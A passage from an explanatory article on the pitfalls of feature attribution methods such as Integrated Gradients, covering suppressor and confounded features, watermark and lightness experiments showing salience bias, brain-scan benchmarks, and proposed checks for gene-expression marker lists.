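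For a patient with $n = 3$, the activities of $A$ and $B$ are 4 and 3. With a baseline of zero, IG gives scores of 4 for $A$ and −3 for $B$, which add up to the output of 1. A reader might conclude that $B$ protects against the disease. For a patient with $n = -5$, the scores are −4 for $A$ and 5 for $B$. $B$ then looks like strong evidence for the disease and $A$ looks like evidence against it, even though $A$ is the only gene that responds to the disease.

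Laboratories deliberately do this kind of subtraction when they measure a gene's RNA by quantitative PCR. To correct for the amount of RNA in the sample, they usually subtract the level of a reference gene, chosen because the disease does not affect it. The reference gene makes the test more accurate, but it is not a marker of the disease.

Whether the suppressor $B$ scores high across patients depends on whether the analyst averages signed or absolute scores. Over many patients, the signed scores average 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$, while the absolute scores average 2.5 and 2.4. The signed scores for $B$ cancel because this model is linear and the baseline is the healthy average. In a deep network, the gradients vary between patients, so a suppressor's signed scores need not cancel.

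### Why good classifiers use uninformative features

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the same example for brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor's reading from the first.

A forward model describes how a brain state produces the measurements, while a backward model recovers the state from the measurements. A classifier is a backward model. Its weights specify how to extract the signal, and extracting it can require a large weight on a sensor that does not contain the signal.

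In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second has almost none (0.04). The best linear classifier nevertheless gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation to 0.92. IG would be less misleading than the weights here, because the second channel varies much less. With the average as the baseline, the root-mean-square score would be 1.8 for the first channel and 0.8 for the second. But among thousands of genes, a suppressor with a score of that size could still outrank many informative ones.

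Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how much weight a suppressor gets. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, the best classifier's weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

The suppressor therefore has a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated, and its IG score is nonzero whenever its value also differs from the baseline. The paper's formula for IG squares the feature values, which is an error for a linear model, but the conclusion holds. Several other methods, including SHAP, also give the suppressor a nonzero score.

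The methods that gave it exactly zero all use statistics of the training data as well as the model. One is Haufe and colleagues' earlier remedy, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the two-gene example, the output $s$ covaries with $A$ but not with $B$, so $B$ gets zero. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applied this remedy to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions.

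*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies a similar correction to nonlinear models, after approximating the model near one input by a linear one. On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images with known informative features, this method gave fewer false positives than the other methods tested.

### Checks that a suppressor passes

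Many of the usual checks on a marker list would not remove $B$. Masking it lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 57%, so it would pass a masking test. It would also tend to pass a knockoff test, because it adds information about the diagnosis beyond what the other genes provide. Retraining with shuffled diagnoses would not help either, because $A$ would no longer predict the diagnosis, and subtracting $B$ from it would not improve the network's predictions.

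Comparing the activity of $B$ in patients and healthy people would reveal the problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* turns this comparison into a requirement called the statistical association property, which says that a method may give a feature a nonzero score only if that feature, taken alone, is associated with the outcome. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), used the same idea to define which features are important and found that many popular methods did poorly on data with suppressors.

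The statistical association property is too strict for some interactions. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two mutations is present, and each mutation independently occurs in half the population. Each mutation is then equally common in patients and healthy people, so a method with this property would have to score both zero, even though together they determine the disease. A feature with a high score but no association with the disease may therefore be a suppressor or part of a real interaction, and an analyst has to find out which.

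### Whether the score is wrong

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, argue that suppressors are a broader problem of machine learning, not a failure of attribution methods as such. The model $A - B$ uses $B$, since changing $B$ alone changes the output. IG is right to give $B$ a nonzero score, because a score of zero would hide how the model works.

But in another sense, the output does not depend on $B$. If the tissue had been frozen later, both genes' measured activity would have changed by the same amount and the output would have stayed the same. *Explainable AI needs formalization* uses such cases to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. IG captures only the effect of changing $B$ alone, which may never happen in a real sample.

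*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct for this. A doctor who saw a high score for age might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older people, or reject a sound model because it appears to rely on age. But the score would be useful to a laboratory that wanted to turn the model into a test, because the test would have to record age as well as blood pressure.

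### Confounders

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome, which makes them associated even if neither affects the other. In the earlier tissue storage example, if most of the tumours came from a hospital that took longer to freeze its samples, the activity of $B$ would differ between tumours and healthy tissue, and a network could use $B$ as a shortcut to tell them apart.

Comparing the two groups would not reveal the confounding, because the association is real in these data. The association would disappear at a hospital that froze all its samples equally fast. Removing a suppressor usually makes a model less accurate everywhere, but removing a confounded feature can make it more accurate at other hospitals. IG scores do not show whether a gene is a suppressor or a confounded feature.

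Some confounded features still make good biomarkers. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an inherited disposition that causes both the symptoms of a disease and visible changes in a brain scan. The changes do not cause the symptoms, but the association comes from stable biology and should hold in other groups of patients.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

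Clark and colleagues tested whether attribution scores can show that a network relies on a confounded feature. In a well-known earlier case, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on pictures of horses. Researchers took this as proof that the method reveals what a network has learned, without checking whether LRP would also highlight a watermark that was unrelated to the class.

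The new study used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. Clark and colleagues added a light, translucent watermark to some of them, in three versions of the data:

- **Class-dependent:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- **Class-independent:** half of each had it.
- **Absent:** no picture had it.

They trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, on each version and tested each network on all three. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture (0.5 is chance).

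| Watermark in training | Tested on class-dependent | Tested on class-independent | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Class-independent | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had clearly learned to use the watermark, since they did much worse when it no longer indicated the class. Those in the second row had learned to classify images despite it.

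Clark and colleagues then computed scores with IG, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two versions of LRP. They took absolute values and divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average score of all pixels in the image. A ratio of 2 means that a watermark pixel scored twice as much as a typical pixel. They did this for every test picture with the watermark and again without it, using the same pixels. The average ratios for IG were:

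| Watermark in training | Test picture with watermark | Same picture without it |
|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Class-independent | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Absent | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The ratio depended mainly on whether the test picture had a watermark, and hardly at all on whether the watermark had indicated the class in training. Across the five methods, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio (64% for IG). The difference in training between the class-dependent and class-independent networks explained only 2% or 3% (2% for IG). A watermark in a random position gave similar results.

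An edge detector, which does not use the network, also gave the watermark high scores. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on salience, meaning how much a feature stands out through brightness or contrast, and only slightly on what the network learned.

The first part of this conclusion is well supported: a high absolute score for the watermark did not show that a network used it as a shortcut. The second part goes further than the experiment supports. The networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the highest scores, but it also lowered their AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85, so the scores may have correctly reflected its effect on their predictions.

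Taking absolute values also removed information that might have distinguished the networks. The watermark should usually push the output towards "dog" in a network that associates it with dogs, but in no consistent direction in a network trained on class-independent watermarks. One could check this by using the same picture without the watermark as the baseline, so that the signed scores add up to the watermark's exact effect on the output.

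### Brightness and distance from the baseline

Part of the effect arises because IG multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. With the default baseline of zeros, a watermark that brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles that pixel's score if the average gradient stays the same.

Clark and colleagues tested the role of brightness by reversing the encoding, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks were equally accurate, but the pixel in the example would now go from 0.6 to 0.2, cutting its score to a third. Consistent with this, the watermark now lowered the ratio for IG in the networks that had seen watermarks in training, though it made no visible difference in the others. Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP also gave lower ratios, while deconvolution, which does not multiply by the pixel's value, still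 gave higher ones.

Distance from the baseline explains only part of the IG ratio for watermarked pictures. If the average gradients had been equally large everywhere, this ratio would have equalled the ratio of the raw pixel values, which was 1.4 in the original encoding. The actual ratios were 1.7 to 2.4, so the gradients must also have been larger at the watermark, and those depend on the network.

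In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, encoded as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the class-dependent version, they darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. In the class-independent version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In a third version, all pictures had the same standard distribution of lightness.

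The networks trained on the class-dependent version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Every method except deconvolution assigned the lightness values a larger share of the attribution in brightened pictures and a smaller share in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained, even where darkness was a sign of an animal. A feature that the network relies on can score low because it is close to the baseline, as with the dark melanoma and the black baseline.

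### Brain scans with known answers

Salience could also distort medical benchmarks. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a method that favours conspicuous features may highlight them whether or not the network uses them. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), for example, compares absolute IG scores from a black baseline with the outlines of brain tumours. A useful control is to treat the image's own brightness as an attribution map. If brightness matches the outlines as well as IG does, IG's match is weak evidence of what the network uses.

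Artificial lesions alone do not solve this problem. In *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026) built two generators that insert lesions at chosen places in healthy brain scans and leave every other pixel unchanged, so the location of the informative pixels is known exactly. But one generator learned to draw lesions as bright, irregular patches, which a method biased towards brightness would also find. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into their surroundings.

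Siegel and colleagues used about 45,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank and changed the prediction task instead of inserting anything into the scans. For the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, the network had to predict its volume minus the part that could be predicted from other brain measurements. If a person's caudate is 12% larger than average and the other measurements predict 10%, the network has to predict the remaining 2%. When they erased the target region from the scans, predictions became almost useless, so they treated any attribution outside the region as an error of the method.

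SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, consistently located the right regions. Grad-CAM often missed them, and LRP with its standard rules highlighted many unrelated areas. On ordinary photographs, however, LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. The main comparison did not include IG, but its close relatives gradient times input and DeepLIFT were also fairly reliable. Siegel and colleagues still preferred SmoothGrad because it needs no baseline, and a value of zero in a brain scan means tissue outside the brain or a fault in the recording, not an absence of disease.

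However, their targets may have created suppressors. To predict the remaining 2%, a network could measure the caudate and subtract what the rest of the brain predicts. The other regions would carry no information about the target by themselves, so erasing the caudate would ruin the predictions, but the network would still use those regions. Some of the attribution outside the caudate could therefore be correct. Erasing everything except the caudate would test this. If accuracy fell, the network had been using the other regions.

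### What to test in gene expression

The watermark and lightness experiments used only images, one basic type of network, absolute scores and default settings. Clark and colleagues also did not control the information in the animals and vehicles, and in some pictures these may have scored at least as high as the watermark. A gene expression table has no edges or neighbouring pixels, so only part of the salience effect could carry over, mainly the part that comes from distance from the baseline.

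How much a gene's distance from the baseline affects its score depends on how the analyst scales the data. If the baseline is zero RNA, genes that are highly active in every tissue lie furthest from it. If the analyst rescales every gene to the same spread and uses the average as the baseline, no gene is further away in general, but a batch effect can still push a group of genes far from the average in some samples. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* used a zero baseline, so its rankings by absolute score could be sensitive to these distances.

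A direct test would apply the watermark design to gene data. A researcher could make three versions of a dataset, adding a fixed shift to fifty genes in 80% of tumours and 20% of normal samples, in half of each, or in none. A change of laboratory might cause a similar shift. The researcher would then train logistic regressions and deeper networks on each version, compare the fifty genes' signed and absolute scores under several baselines, and measure how much the shift changes each model's output. In a linear model, a gene with zero weight scores zero however large the shift, so any salience effect would have to come from genes with nonzero weights.

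A simpler check of an existing marker list needs no new training. The analyst can rank the genes by their average absolute distance from the baseline, without using the network, and count how many of the top genes are also on the list. If most are, the network has contributed little to the list.
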